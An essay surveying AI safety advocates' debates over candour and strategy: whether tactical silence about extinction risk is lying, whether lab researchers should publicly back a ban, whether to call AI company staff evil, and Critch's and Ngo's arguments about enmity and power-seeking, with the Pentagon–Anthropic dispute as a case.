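Three versions of the complaint have drawn the most discussion. Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour consider tactical silence a form of lying. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks it is also bad tactics, because listeners notice when a speaker is embarrassed. Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau want safety researchers inside AI companies to say publicly that they would prefer a ban.

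All of them ask people to be candid about their own beliefs. Some also accuse others of dishonesty, cowardice or worse, and those accusations need further argument. Someone can say "I think this technology could kill everyone" without commenting on the people who build AI or the colleagues who keep quiet.

### Is strategic silence a lie?

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Gabe describe a line of reasoning they kept hearing from people in AI safety, business and politics. According to this reasoning, stopping AI progress would be wonderful but won't happen, and asking for it would make someone less credible when they ask for something achievable. People who reason this way therefore decide to be tactical in what they say, without stating outright falsehoods.

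Their case against this comes to five steps:

1. Many people in AI safety believe that a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work.
2. They say little about this in public and a good deal about milder proposals.
3. Listeners predictably conclude that these people think AI companies can safely carry on.
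4. Hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive.
5. These people are therefore lying, and they should stop.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company sets out the safety measures it must have before it builds more powerful systems. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, had presented such policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe complained that Dario Amodei was using them to make a moratorium look like the most extreme form of an extreme position. They also said people kept telling them that they were a minority even within AI safety.

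When the post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected to step 4, saying that people normally call this misleading, or at most a lie by omission, and that the word "lying" was a trick that left the other side defending a loaded term. The objection is fair, but most of the argument still holds if we replace "lying" with "misleading", since listeners still end up with a false belief. The further charge of "lying for personal gain" doesn't hold, because the people accused say they want influence to reduce the risk, and nothing in the five steps shows that they want it for themselves.

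The same commenter drew a comparison with someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. That person isn't being dishonest unless they deny wanting $20.

This is right about second-best policies in general, but the wage comparison works so well because everyone knows how wage campaigns work. Nobody who hears a campaigner ask for $15 concludes that the campaigner thinks $16 would be ruinous. In 2023 few politicians knew what AI safety researchers wanted. A politician who heard a researcher praise a scaling policy could reasonably infer that the researcher was content for companies to keep scaling under it. The comparison therefore applies only to advocates who make clear that the policy they support is less than they want.

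Step 1 is harder to check. Leahy and Gabe wanted Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center to announce that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, and that if it didn't, there was a more than 10% chance that everyone would die. Another commenter asked whether most people at these organisations believed that. If they don't, that explains their silence, and requiring everyone to declare their support would lead to accusations that "genuine disagreement is secret dishonesty".

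Leahy and Gabe had called Christiano's silence the loudest of all. He published his views on the Forum the day their post appeared there. He thought a global, lasting and enforced pause would significantly reduce the risk if the world were united behind it, which it wasn't. He was unsure about a pause in the West alone, because companies could later catch up quickly using accumulated hardware, and development might move to countries with laxer rules. He also thought governments that shared his view of the risk should already be adopting rules that would often lead to temporary pauses. So he did hold something like the belief they suspected, but his reasons for not campaigning on it had nothing to do with personal gain.

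The charge fits better when someone has asked a direct question. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's old remark about superhuman machine intelligence threatening humanity's existence, then turned to jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, told the senators that Altman hadn't said what his worst fear was. Asked again, Altman said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". Even a commenter who found Leahy and Gabe's tone too combative called this a lie of omission. Altman may have become less worried since his original remark, in which case he had nothing to hide. But the senators couldn't tell from his answer whether he still feared extinction.

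A commenter who works in animal advocacy thought the post would rule out compromise. Social movements often play an inside game, seeking influence through private access to companies and officials rather than public pressure, and insiders can't open every meeting by asking for their ideal outcome. Leahy and Gabe reply that tactical speech misleads allies as well as opponents and makes such speech more acceptable for everyone else. They also point out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have ties to the AI safety community, and take this as a sign of what the inside game has produced. That history shows that access failed to prevent a race, but not that blunt outsiders would have prevented it. Another commenter thought the pair might help simply as a radical flank, the extreme part of a movement that can make its moderates look reasonable.

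### Do listeners notice embarrassment?

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argues that listeners are good at picking up how a speaker feels about the worry that AI could cause extinction. If the speaker acts as though the worry is shameful, listeners will treat it as shameful, but they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as a serious and widely shared concern. He also argues that officials are more willing to hear about extinction than most speakers assume. He concludes that advocates should say what actually worries them, plainly and often, even if they work in policy.

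He is talking about courage in what people say, which he thinks is compatible with good manners. An advocate can explain their beliefs to a senator, say that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offer to work together where their interests overlap. His example of cowardice is someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger but says only that we can all agree it would be bad if terrorists used AI to make bioweapons. He also objects when people who think the risk is large argue that even a tiny risk would deserve attention.

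Mild wording can hide how much two people disagree. In 2023, Soares commented on OpenAI's plan for AGI. Altman changed some of the text, but as far as Soares could tell, he didn't change his mind about the important points. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, Soares guessed that he had been too gentle and had mentioned so many points of agreement that his objections looked minor. He added blunter versions of his comments next to the originals, which showed readers how much he disagreed.

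In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to his book with Yudkowsky, Soares gives their reasons for talking about extinction rather than substituting job losses, bioterrorism or data centres' water use. When people argue about issues they consider secondary, their arguments tend to sound slightly wrong, for the same reasons they consider those issues secondary. Rules against deepfakes won't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. There may also be too little time to spend years leading people towards the subject. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they don't claim expertise in politics.

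In the comments under Soares's essay, a newcomer suggested opening with job losses and deepfakes, and a member of the campaign group PauseAI replied that it had already tried something similar. PauseAI hoped that people who joined over copyright or jobs would later come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. The organisers of a Facebook group called Artists Against Generative AI, which had about 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. The member now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does. Nobody knows why the earlier approach failed, and one group's experience is weak evidence, but few reports come from people who tried the indirect approach and gave it up.

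Soares's own evidence is mostly anecdotal. At a dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries: that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe people off the map, and that this could start within three years.

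An official who goes to dinner with people worried about AI isn't a typical official, and Soares knows that readers will suspect selection. For that reason he describes how he and Yudkowsky collected endorsements for their book:

- They emailed famous strangers and got few replies.
- Most people who work in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, some of whom praised the book privately.
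- They approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.
- Almost everyone they reached through a distant personal connection thought the issue important, and most endorsed the book.

This is more disclosure than most authors offer. The qualified statement came from Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who doubted that AI's current path leads to extinction but thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. One commenter still found the evidence only moderately convincing, because authors choose blurbs for their strength. Endorsing a book also doesn't commit anyone to voting for a treaty. Soares reports that none of the members of Congress who had praised the book in private would do so in public, which suggests that they, at least, still expected speaking openly to harm them.

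Soares and a friend disagreed about the lesson of SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While the friend was helping to draft it, Soares advised making it far more explicit about extinction. The friend thought the veto proved this advice wrong, since a slightly weaker bill might have become law, but Soares thought it proved him right. Senator Ted Cruz had warned that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance had warned that it would protect established firms from competition. Both were treating AI as an ordinary industry. Soares asked why anyone who expected everybody to die would propose annual reports, and he thought politicians could sense something suspicious.

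He admits that an outcome each of them could fit to their existing view doesn't help decide between the two views. In Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked Soares who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have. Soares answered that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he said hindsight might be colouring his memory. That is a large concession, because it means his advice suits advocates who want the public to understand the danger, rather than those who want a modest law this year.

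Shlegeris also doubted that the people he knew lacked conviction. He thought the dinner story was evidence about which beliefs people receive well, but little evidence about how to express them. He considered it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious, since the listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're an idiot. It is better to state the worry plainly and say which parts are contentious. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe, and said he wasn't asking anyone to fake certainty.

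Shlegeris and Soares disagreed about why Washington had become more receptive. Shlegeris attributed the change almost entirely to better AI systems. Soares thought blunt speakers were responsible for much of it. He said that congressional staff had received him well since the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before the Chinese company DeepSeek changed the conversation. Another commenter, who had written a policy report mostly in 2023, recalled fierce private resistance to the word "extinction" and even to "AGI", and thought candour had been counterproductive then but no longer was. Soares's friend from SB 1047 similarly said that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

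Candid criticism also has to include the critic's caveats. One commenter put the risk at about 25% and feared that a badly designed stop could make things worse. The commenter compared "stop" to the Iranian leftists' slogan that the Shah's regime had to end. The leftists had a case against the regime, but their slogan was a poor guide because so much depended on what replaced it. Someone with these views would be overstating them by saying "this is reckless and should stop".

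### Speaking from inside an AI company

Bagiński and Buteau wrote for people who take jobs at AI companies in the hope of making them safer, while believing that the world would be better off with a ban. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments are unlikely to agree to stop unless it is common knowledge that informed people want them to.
2. When safety researchers at AI companies say nothing, outsiders assume that responsible people have the race under control.
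3. A researcher can support an international ban and keep working at a company for as long as there isn't one.
4. Researchers who would prefer a ban should therefore say so in public.

For step 3, they point to the Cold War. The United States didn't cut its nuclear arsenal alone, but it could show it was willing to if the other side did too. They also ask influential researchers to press their employers to let staff speak without retaliation.

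They also want the AI safety community to praise people who join a lab and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay quiet. They argue that outsiders can't tell a sincere reformer from someone who joined for the salary, and that a statement made against the speaker's own interests helps to distinguish them.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that a ban wasn't remotely achievable and that other policies would do more good. In the researcher's view, public statements would either go unnoticed or annoy the people the researcher was trying to influence, and senior managers might come to see safety staff as radical troublemakers. The researcher asked critics to consider that someone might simply disagree before concluding that the person had been corrupted.

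Staff at AI companies are under pressure to be careful about what they publish and post. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces tighter control to about 2022, when companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look.

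Under these conditions outsiders can't learn much from silence. Suppose 50 of a company's 100 safety researchers privately favour a ban, but only five say so. Then 45 of the 95 silent researchers, or 47%, favour one. Officials who take the silence for contentment and activists who take it for hidden support are both mistaken.

The comments under Bagiński and Buteau's post show how varied the hidden views can be. One person at OpenAI called it really bad to race towards superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe. An Anthropic employee who works on making AI more capable said that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and hadn't found that saying such things within the company hurt them. Another OpenAI employee thought the odds of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny, and opposed a pause because it would deprive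 people of AI's benefits. A researcher who had signed the 2023 pause letter now thought it premature, and worried that early calls for a pause use up the political will needed for a later one. These people chose to comment, so anyone who feared for their job is probably missing. Even so, some insiders oppose a ban on its merits, and some who support one can safely say so.

Soares joined the exchange. He thought that if even a dozen respected people at one lab spoke out, it would be easier for their colleagues, and eventually the company's leaders, to do the same. He suggested that a researcher could mention in passing, at the start or end of an interview about technical work, that the whole situation is crazy and that stopping would be better. If the company then withdrew permission to give interviews, he would consider that a good reason to work elsewhere. The DeepMind researcher answered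 that large companies are bureaucracies, and that a press office's attempts to avoid bad headlines are little evidence of how the people who choose safety techniques or make decisions in an emergency would act.

A researcher who speaks out could lose a lot if their influence rests on the trust of a few executives, but very little if they have no access to executives. Those who find the restrictions on speaking intolerable can resign and explain why, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026.

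The proposal to treat silent researchers with suspicion has a different flaw. One commenter predicted that, once speaking out became the norm, peer pressure would push people to make more extreme statements than they believed. Bagiński and Buteau replied that they weren't threatening anybody and didn't want people to profess support they don't feel. But if respect and friendship depend on making a declaration, some people will make it to keep their friends. Governments would then learn less from each declaration, which defeats the purpose of asking for them.

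### Does candour require calling people evil?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller took Soares's essay as a reason to go much further. He argued that advocates who believe AI companies are endangering everyone's children should call the companies' leaders and staff evil and ostracise them until they quit and become whistleblowers. Parents denounce anyone they see threatening their children, and Miller thinks that if advocates don't do the same, the public will decide that they don't really believe in the threat.

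Believing that AI work may kill everyone doesn't commit anyone to believing that the people doing it are evil. The second belief also requires claims about what those people know, what they intend and whether they have a reasonable excuse. One employee who replied to Miller works on capabilities at Anthropic because he thinks that doing so lowers the overall risk, and he puts the chance that this is a horrible mistake at around 25%. An advocate might think him wrong, or even culpably reckless, without thinking him evil. Another commenter believed that most people at big AI companies were contributing to the worst atrocity in history, yet wouldn't call them evil, because people who do terrible things in one setting may behave decently in others.

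Being candid requires people to make the accusation only if they already believe it. By Leahy and Gabe's definition, Miller might be misleading people if he kept his opinion of lab staff to himself. But someone who doesn't share that opinion would be saying something false if they repeated it to sound serious.

Miller's separate point about credibility may be partly right. Listeners do notice when people who are alarmed about an industry are friends with those who work in it. But advocates can explain why they blame some people less than others, and can also condemn particular acts. The Anthropic employee himself thought it fair to criticise companies that break commitments and people who make cowardly statements to win favour.

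The two sides also argued about whether stigma works. Miller cited the campaigns against slavery, landmines and biological weapons. A critic replied that militant vegans who call meat-eaters murderers mostly put people off, and that a small movement may lose if it forces onlookers to decide who the villain is. Someone else pointed out that nearly everyone eats meat, whereas few people build frontier AI, so the public wouldn't feel accused. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the tactic would make him less willing to talk to the people using it. By then, people in the thread had made comparisons with Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. Barak, many of whose relatives were murdered in the Holocaust, found the comparisons abhorrent. He is only one person, but Miller hoped to influence people like him, and the exchange had pushed him towards enmity.

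Soares, who moderated the discussion, thought it relevant to ask whether people lack courage if they consider the work evil but avoid the word out of social discomfort. He treated asking whether AI company staff are evil as a slide into controversy for its own sake.

### Should advocates rebut misrepresentation?

Advocates also disagree about how to respond when others attack them. Relations between AI safety and AI ethics have been bad for years. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) writes that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two terms meant nearly the same thing until he entered the field in 2022 and learned that the camps "despise each other".

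After the extinction statement of May 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that advocates had been too passive, habitually ignoring hostile critics or answering them with the utmost politeness. Meanwhile, "TESCREAL", an unflattering acronym that lumps effective altruism together with transhumanism and several other movements, was spreading among academics, and critics on Twitter were suggesting that William MacAskill was a eugenicist. The writer argued that readers who repeatedly see a charge go unanswered will tend to believe it, and that people who think it unfair will keep quiet if they assume they are alone. The writer therefore urged advocates to correct false claims publicly and call out bullying, if only for the sake of those watching, and mentioned defamation suits as an extreme option.

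The writer believed nearly all the hostility came from the other side, but based this on personal impressions of Twitter and asked for counter-evidence. Another participant thought rebuttals wouldn't have prevented the quarrel. In this person's view, critics were angry because they thought people worried about extinction ignored present harms and made them worse, and this complaint was partly accurate. Correcting a false statement about MacAskill doesn't address that complaint. A third participant suggested first working out whether the loudest critics influence anyone whose opinion matters.

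The strongest reply was that correction helps only if the audience can accept the true view. MacAskill has written that a woman with a temporary condition that would give her child terrible migraines should wait a few weeks and conceive a different child. Most people would probably find this sensible, but some definitions of eugenics cover it, and some philosophers of disability consider such preferences bigoted. The person who raised this example thought it misleading and unfair to call MacAskill a eugenicist without explanation, but thought a lawsuit would fail. They worried more about total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing. It has had prominent supporters among people concerned about AI, and in theory it can favour accepting a large risk of catastrophe for a small chance of creating vast numbers of happy digital minds.

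The difference between an invented view and an exaggerated one affects what advocates can expect from a rebuttal more than whether they should write one. If the critic invented the view, an accurate account will help with almost any fair-minded reader, but if the critic exaggerated a real view, the correction has to include the part that some readers will dislike. An advocate who writes only that MacAskill is not a eugenicist, and leaves out the migraine case, invites the critic to quote that case next.

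## The case for reducing hostility

Even an accurate accusation can convince two groups that they are enemies. In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, Andrew Critch (2026) argues that some activists are doing this while warning people about AI, and that it makes a catastrophe more likely. Critch, an AI researcher who once worked at MIRI and now runs Encultured AI, was already asking people in May 2023 to vilify OpenAI less. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote about the subject in 2024, thinks advocates also provoke hostility by accumulating power, however politely they speak.

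### How talk of enemies could lead to catastrophe

Critch argues that telling people they have enemies makes destructive conflict more likely, and that conflict between groups with powerful AI could end in catastrophe. Enemies, in this sense, each expect the other to seek their harm and stop looking for agreements that would benefit both. Conflict does not require enmity. A union and an employer can fight bitterly over pay while looking for a settlement, and Critch accepts that this kind of conflict can be constructive.

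The first step could work like this. Suppose a government and an AI company could both gain from a deal on safety testing. A side that makes an offer gains 4 units if the other side is open to a deal, and loses 6 if the other side is an enemy who will exploit the offer. If q is the probability that the other side is an enemy, the expected value of an offer is 4(1 − q) − 6q, or 4 − 10q. An offer is therefore worth making only if q is below 40%.

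If the government thinks there is a 30% chance that the company is an enemy, making an offer is worth +1. If a well-known commentator persuades the government that the chance is 50%, an offer is worth −1 and the government makes none. The company sees that no offer has come, becomes more suspicious and withholds its own. They end up behaving as enemies even if neither was one at the start. But if the company really was an enemy, the commentator has saved the government from a serious mistake, so whether the warning helps or harms depends largely on whether it is true.

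Critch grades statements by how strongly they promote enmity. In his examples, a speaker called Alice talks about the leaders of two groups in a tense and dangerous relationship:

| What Alice says | Her audience | Critch's grade |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure", or that she would rather the leaders answered | Someone from a third group, who asks in private | None |
| The leaders basically hate each other | One colleague with no connection to either group | Minimal |
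| The same | A few colleagues connected to both groups | Weak |
| Obviously, each group wants to destroy the other if it can | A meeting that involves both groups | Moderate |
| One leader hates the other and wants to destroy them | The public, in a prominent post addressed to the second leader | Strong |

The grades depend on both the audience and the accusation. Both change between the third and fourth rows, so readers can't tell which matters more. In the first row, "I'm not sure" is a lie if Alice is certain that the leaders hate each other. Referring the question to the leaders withholds her opinion without misstating it, which is enough to follow Critch's advice. He asks people to consider how much, how often and where they bring up enmity, even when they are confident that it exists.

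He believes that promoting enmity raises the risk from AI overall, but he doesn't try to prove it. He argues only that there is a way it could do harm, and admits that the benefits of open discussion might outweigh that harm.

### Yudkowsky's message to Pete Hegseth

Critch thinks perhaps hundreds of people promote enmity around AI. Many of his observations come from private conversations he considers impolite to publish, so readers can't check them. His public example is a message from Eliezer Yudkowsky to Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War.

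Yudkowsky wrote it during a dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use of its AI. On 26 February 2026 Dario Amodei rejected the government's final offer, but said Anthropic would prefer to keep serving the Pentagon with two safeguards in place. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, a senior Pentagon official then called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", President Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools, and Hegseth declared that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. In his announcement, reproduced in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk* (Peacock, 2026), Hegseth accused Anthropic of "duplicity" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism.

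Yudkowsky then claimed in a public post that AI company leaders would, if they could, "discard you like used toilet paper". Critch doesn't think they would. He also found it odd that none of the top-ranked replies asked whether it was helpful to promote enmity between military leaders and AI developers.

In the comments, Critch added that Yudkowsky had attacked both Hegseth and Amodei across several posts, stirring up each camp against the other. One commenter then reread the post and thought Critch had misdescribed it, and that Yudkowsky was using Hegseth to address politicians in general and warn them that AI leaders saw them as an obstacle. A passage quoted in the discussion supports this reading. In it, Yudkowsky writes "you, politicians", and argues that crushing Anthropic made Sam Altman look less important, since Altman would now have to take orders from Trump's appointees too.

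The post can't have started the hostility, because the insults and the ban came first. Nobody has shown that it influenced Hegseth, either. The post illustrates what Critch objects to, but it isn't evidence that such statements lead to conflict.

Other commenters had a more practical worry about how officials might react if they believed the warning. One feared that governments would restrict developers' safety measures in the name of sovereignty. Another largely agreed with Yudkowsky but suspected that members of the administration would want the power of advanced AI for themselves. In this dispute the Pentagon was demanding fewer safeguards, so persuading officials that AI companies were their enemies could easily have made them want more control over AI rather than less AI.

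### Warnings about real enemies

One objection in the comments is that enmity is often one-sided. If AI companies already treat the public or its politicians as obstacles, and the politicians haven't noticed, a warning protects the politicians. Without it, in the calculation above, they would keep making offers and lose 6 units each time. Critch agrees that people can benefit from a warning about their enemies, but he denies that Yudkowsky's post was such a warning.

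Another commenter described a case closer to what many AI safety advocates believe, in which one group is harming another by mistake and the victims would act sooner if they were angry. Anger might then help the victims even if the first group means well. Someone replied that anger also makes the first group harder to persuade, leads the victims to waste effort on attacks that achieve nothing, and may provoke the first group to hit back and win. Advocates have particular reason to worry about retaliation because they have far less money than AI companies.

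Another objection is that hostility gives the weaker side leverage. If one party treats another as an enemy without suffering for it, the victim can make the hostility harm the aggressor too, who must then negotiate or fight openly. The commenter who proposed this described open warfare as winning "by means of everyone losing", which would not help people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

The Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic is a rough test of whether threats make the other side agree to terms. Amodei didn't give up his safeguards when Hegseth threatened punishment. Six days later the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which appeared to end the chance of further negotiation, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic gave a warmer account in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily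 and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, saying that the talks had been productive and that the designation covered only work done directly under the department's contracts. Hegseth later called Amodei an "ideological lunatic" at a Senate hearing, according to The Verge's *Pete Hegseth goes out of his way to call Anthropic CEO*.

This is one case, and the stronger party made the threats. Still, it suggests a limit to the leverage argument, since threats can produce a deal only when the threatened party can escape them by agreeing to something it could accept. Telling an AI company "we will oppose you until you let outsiders test your models" offers it a way out, which calling its staff enemies of humanity does not.

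Gabriel Alfour, who co-wrote the argument that tactical silence is lying, defends thinking in terms of enemies. In *How to think about enemies*, he defines enmity as a lasting clash of interests in which neither side expects reconciliation soon, and he says an enemy needn't be evil. His example is Greenpeace. In 2019 Greenpeace USA and more than 600 other organisations promised Congress they would "vigorously oppose" legislation promoting nuclear power or carbon capture. Alfour argues that supporters of nuclear power who refuse to see Greenpeace as an enemy lose to it. He also thinks enemies become more willing to negotiate once their opponents have some power.

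Much of Alfour's disagreement with Critch is about the word "enemy". Enemies in Alfour's sense obey rules, form alliances against greater dangers and make deals where their interests overlap. Critch would call most of that "conflict". They do disagree about whether meekness or hostility is the larger risk. Alfour thinks nice people are so reluctant to fight that worrying about becoming too aggressive is itself a sign of meekness, whereas Critch thinks AI safety activists are already too eager to describe people as enemies.

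Some of Alfour's readers thought his article showed the danger of his approach. One said five minutes of searching had turned up an argument against market solutions that Alfour hadn't mentioned: a rich country might pay a dictator to ruin a poor country's environment. Another pointed out that Alfour's only source was a joint letter mainly about fossil fuels, and that the hundreds of groups that signed it may have compromised on its wording. This reader thought nearly every political group sets its standards for accusing outsiders too low. Alfour replied that demanding extra rigour only for criticism makes people think too well of others.

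Alfour's main example is OpenAI. He complains that members of LessWrong recommended jobs there because of its safety work, and that some of this work, a method of training AI systems on human feedback, then helped to produce ChatGPT. Alfour says that anyone thinking in terms of enemies would have expected a company racing to build AGI to use all its research for that purpose. But an advocate with a realistic view of what the company wants could make the same prediction without regarding it as an enemy.

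Friendliness carries a risk. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, warned of "opposition-capture", in which AI companies do good things in exchange for immunity from critics. *AI #161 Part 2* quotes him as saying that this has worked well for Altman so far. Advocates can follow Critch's advice without granting such immunity. For example, they can welcome a company's donation to safety research and criticise its next AI model the same week.

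### Does restraint distort the truth?

Another of Critch's critics cared more about honesty than winning. This critic argued that speakers who keep asking whether a true statement might promote enmity will leave some out, and their listeners will form a false picture.

The critic's example was the relationship between Amodei and Altman, which the critic thinks has gone well beyond ordinary rivalry. Policymakers attend summits assuming that the heads of AI companies can work together like normal business leaders, and researchers write plans that depend on their cooperation. If they can't work together, being polite about the relationship leads to bad plans. The critic added that many people regard the search for truth as almost sacred and turn against anyone who compromises it even slightly for another aim.

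This is the same problem as filtered evidence, and it is the strongest objection to Critch. His advice still works in many cases, because policymakers usually need something narrower than a verdict on whether two people hate each other. Someone reviewing a plan could write that it fails unless Anthropic and OpenAI cooperate, list the times they haven't, and say how likely they are to cooperate now. That would give policymakers the relevant evidence, which a joke about the two men at a dinner they both attend would not.

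Sometimes a hostile belief is relevant. If an official asks whether two companies will share a warning about a dangerous AI system, an adviser who thinks the companies' leaders would rather see each other fail should say so.

Critch also suggests objecting when somebody else promotes enmity, with remarks such as "I don't think it's helpful for the world when you promote enmity around AI". He expects some people to answer that he is tone policing. He replies that real policing involves the threat of force and he threatens nobody, so he prefers the term "tone moderating".

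This overlooks the usual complaint about tone policing, that discussing someone's manner lets people avoid what they said. If an activist says that an executive concealed a failed safety test, replying "that's escalatory" doesn't settle whether it's true. The moderator should address that question too. Critch did so with Yudkowsky, saying he thought the claim about AI leaders was untrue before discussing its effects. But he gives no example of such a remark calming an argument about AI, and a commenter was still asking for one.

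### Condemning the act without branding the person

The most heated exchange under Critch's post began when a commenter said that no compromise is possible with people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity, and that if they won't stop voluntarily, "they absolutely are enemies". Another replied that countries at war still find diplomacy and treaties useful. Political decisions about healthcare or foreign aid also cost thousands of lives, and a healthy country needs its citizens to be able to argue about them without facing force.

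A third participant proposed a middle course of saying that someone is doing a terrible thing without saying that they are the kind of person who does terrible things. The participant described the second accusation as writing to someone's "identity slot". An advocate might tell an engineer, "You are helping to build something that could kill everyone, and you should stop." This condemns the engineer's actions as severely as "you are a murderer" would, but makes no claim about what the engineer wants.

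The participant gave two reasons for the distinction. People who accept that they are evil may feel free to do other evil things, and people who might have talked them out of it may decide that they can't be persuaded. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence for the first reason, and the accusation could also have the opposite effect, since some people leave a job because they can't bear to see themselves as evil. The second reason is more convincing because it doesn't depend on guessing how the accused will react. If everyone in an advocate's circle thinks an engineer is a monster, fewer of them will try to talk to the engineer.

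The first commenter was not persuaded and argued that companies can replace any researcher who quits, because others want the eight-figure salaries. Persuading one researcher to quit would therefore deprive a company only of the difference in skill between that researcher and the replacement. The commenter wanted to stop the industry and wasn't trying to win over its staff.

That is a fair point against relying on private persuasion. But a campaign for a law needs witnesses from inside the companies, and Jacob Coxon worked at one of them until he resigned. A movement that treats every employee as a murderer will find it harder to recruit such witnesses.

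### Do advocates provoke opposition by seeking power?

Gentler language won't help much if opponents are reacting to what advocates do. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. He doesn't mean that its members are selfish. His examples are raising large sums, gaining influence in governments and companies, trying to control which values AI systems have, withholding research and AI models, recruiting students, and giving preference in jobs and grants to people who worry about AI risk.

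Every movement does some of this, but Ngo thinks the AI safety community does more of it than most advocacy groups because its members focus on results, feel great urgency and concentrate on a narrow elite. He offers no measurements, so the comparison is an informed impression.

He next claims that the world defends itself against people who seek power, whatever their reasons. Journalists describe a conspiracy, critics attack billionaire funding, AI ethics researchers ask whose values AI will follow, and accelerationists organise around open-source AI. This suspicion is sensible, because someone who wants to save the world would raise money and place allies in government, and so would someone who wants to run it. Outsiders can therefore infer almost nothing about motive from those acts.

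Ngo also expects the struggle to get harder. As AI becomes more important, people who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in, and strategies that depend on power will become riskier. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits this prediction well. Anthropic, which has roots in the AI safety community, had gained enough influence to matter to the US military, and then ended up fighting the US government.

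Ngo suggests two better aims. One is legitimacy, which includes informing the public and creating mechanisms to prevent anyone from gaining too much power through AI. By the reasoning above, this should reassure outsiders most when advocates support limits that also bind their own allies, since people who only wanted power wouldn't do that. The other is competence. Ngo expects officials to take AI more seriously as it improves, so he thinks advocates should care less about whether decision-makers are worried today and more about whether they would respond sensibly in a crisis. His expectation has been only partly borne out so far. In September 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies called for slower development, while Trump called the fears a hoax.

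Ngo later added a practical point that he thought might be his most important, which is that people who believe it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well will try to control others, because others might ruin the plan. This provokes resistance, which makes them more worried and leads them to seek more control. He would rather they made contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

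A later reviewer on LessWrong gave the post a score of zero. The reviewer thought Ngo had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue, though they didn't dispute his facts. In the reviewer's view, American voters are now so divided into two camps that any prominent issue will split them unless the country changes its electoral system. Advocates therefore face a trade-off, because the public attention they need to pass laws also brings polarisation. The reviewer gave no data for this. Even if the reviewer is right and good behaviour won't prevent the backlash, advocates could still make it worse by grabbing for power.

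Mike Levine made a more basic objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, in reply to a suggestion that advocates had created the conflict with industry by seeking influence. Levine argued that this treats an unregulated industry as the natural order and any attempt at oversight as aggression. He thought companies with money at stake were always going to resist rules, and that advocates had at most "activated and organized" opposition that already existed. He believes the industry's campaigners attack effective altruism because they expect the attacks to help them win, and would do so even if the movement sought no influence.

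On either account, we would expect opposition to appear after advocates gain influence, so its timing can't settle the question. Hegseth's announcement suggests that each is partly right. As Levine would predict, he had a reason for the fight that was unrelated to the AI safety movement, since he wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. But he could present a contract dispute as a plot by effective altruists only because the movement had become well known and well connected. Advocates who follow Ngo's advice shouldn't expect the industry to stop opposing regulation, but they can reasonably hope to give it less to cite against them when it tries to win over everyone else.

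### The split between AI ethics and AI safety

Ngo's argument works better for AI ethics researchers, who mostly want tighter control of AI companies too. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes what each camp says about the other, and the ethics camp's complaints overlap heavily with Ngo's list. Its members object that safety advocates recruit university students, place sympathisers in influential positions and claim to speak for humanity while drawing on a narrow group of highly educated white men.

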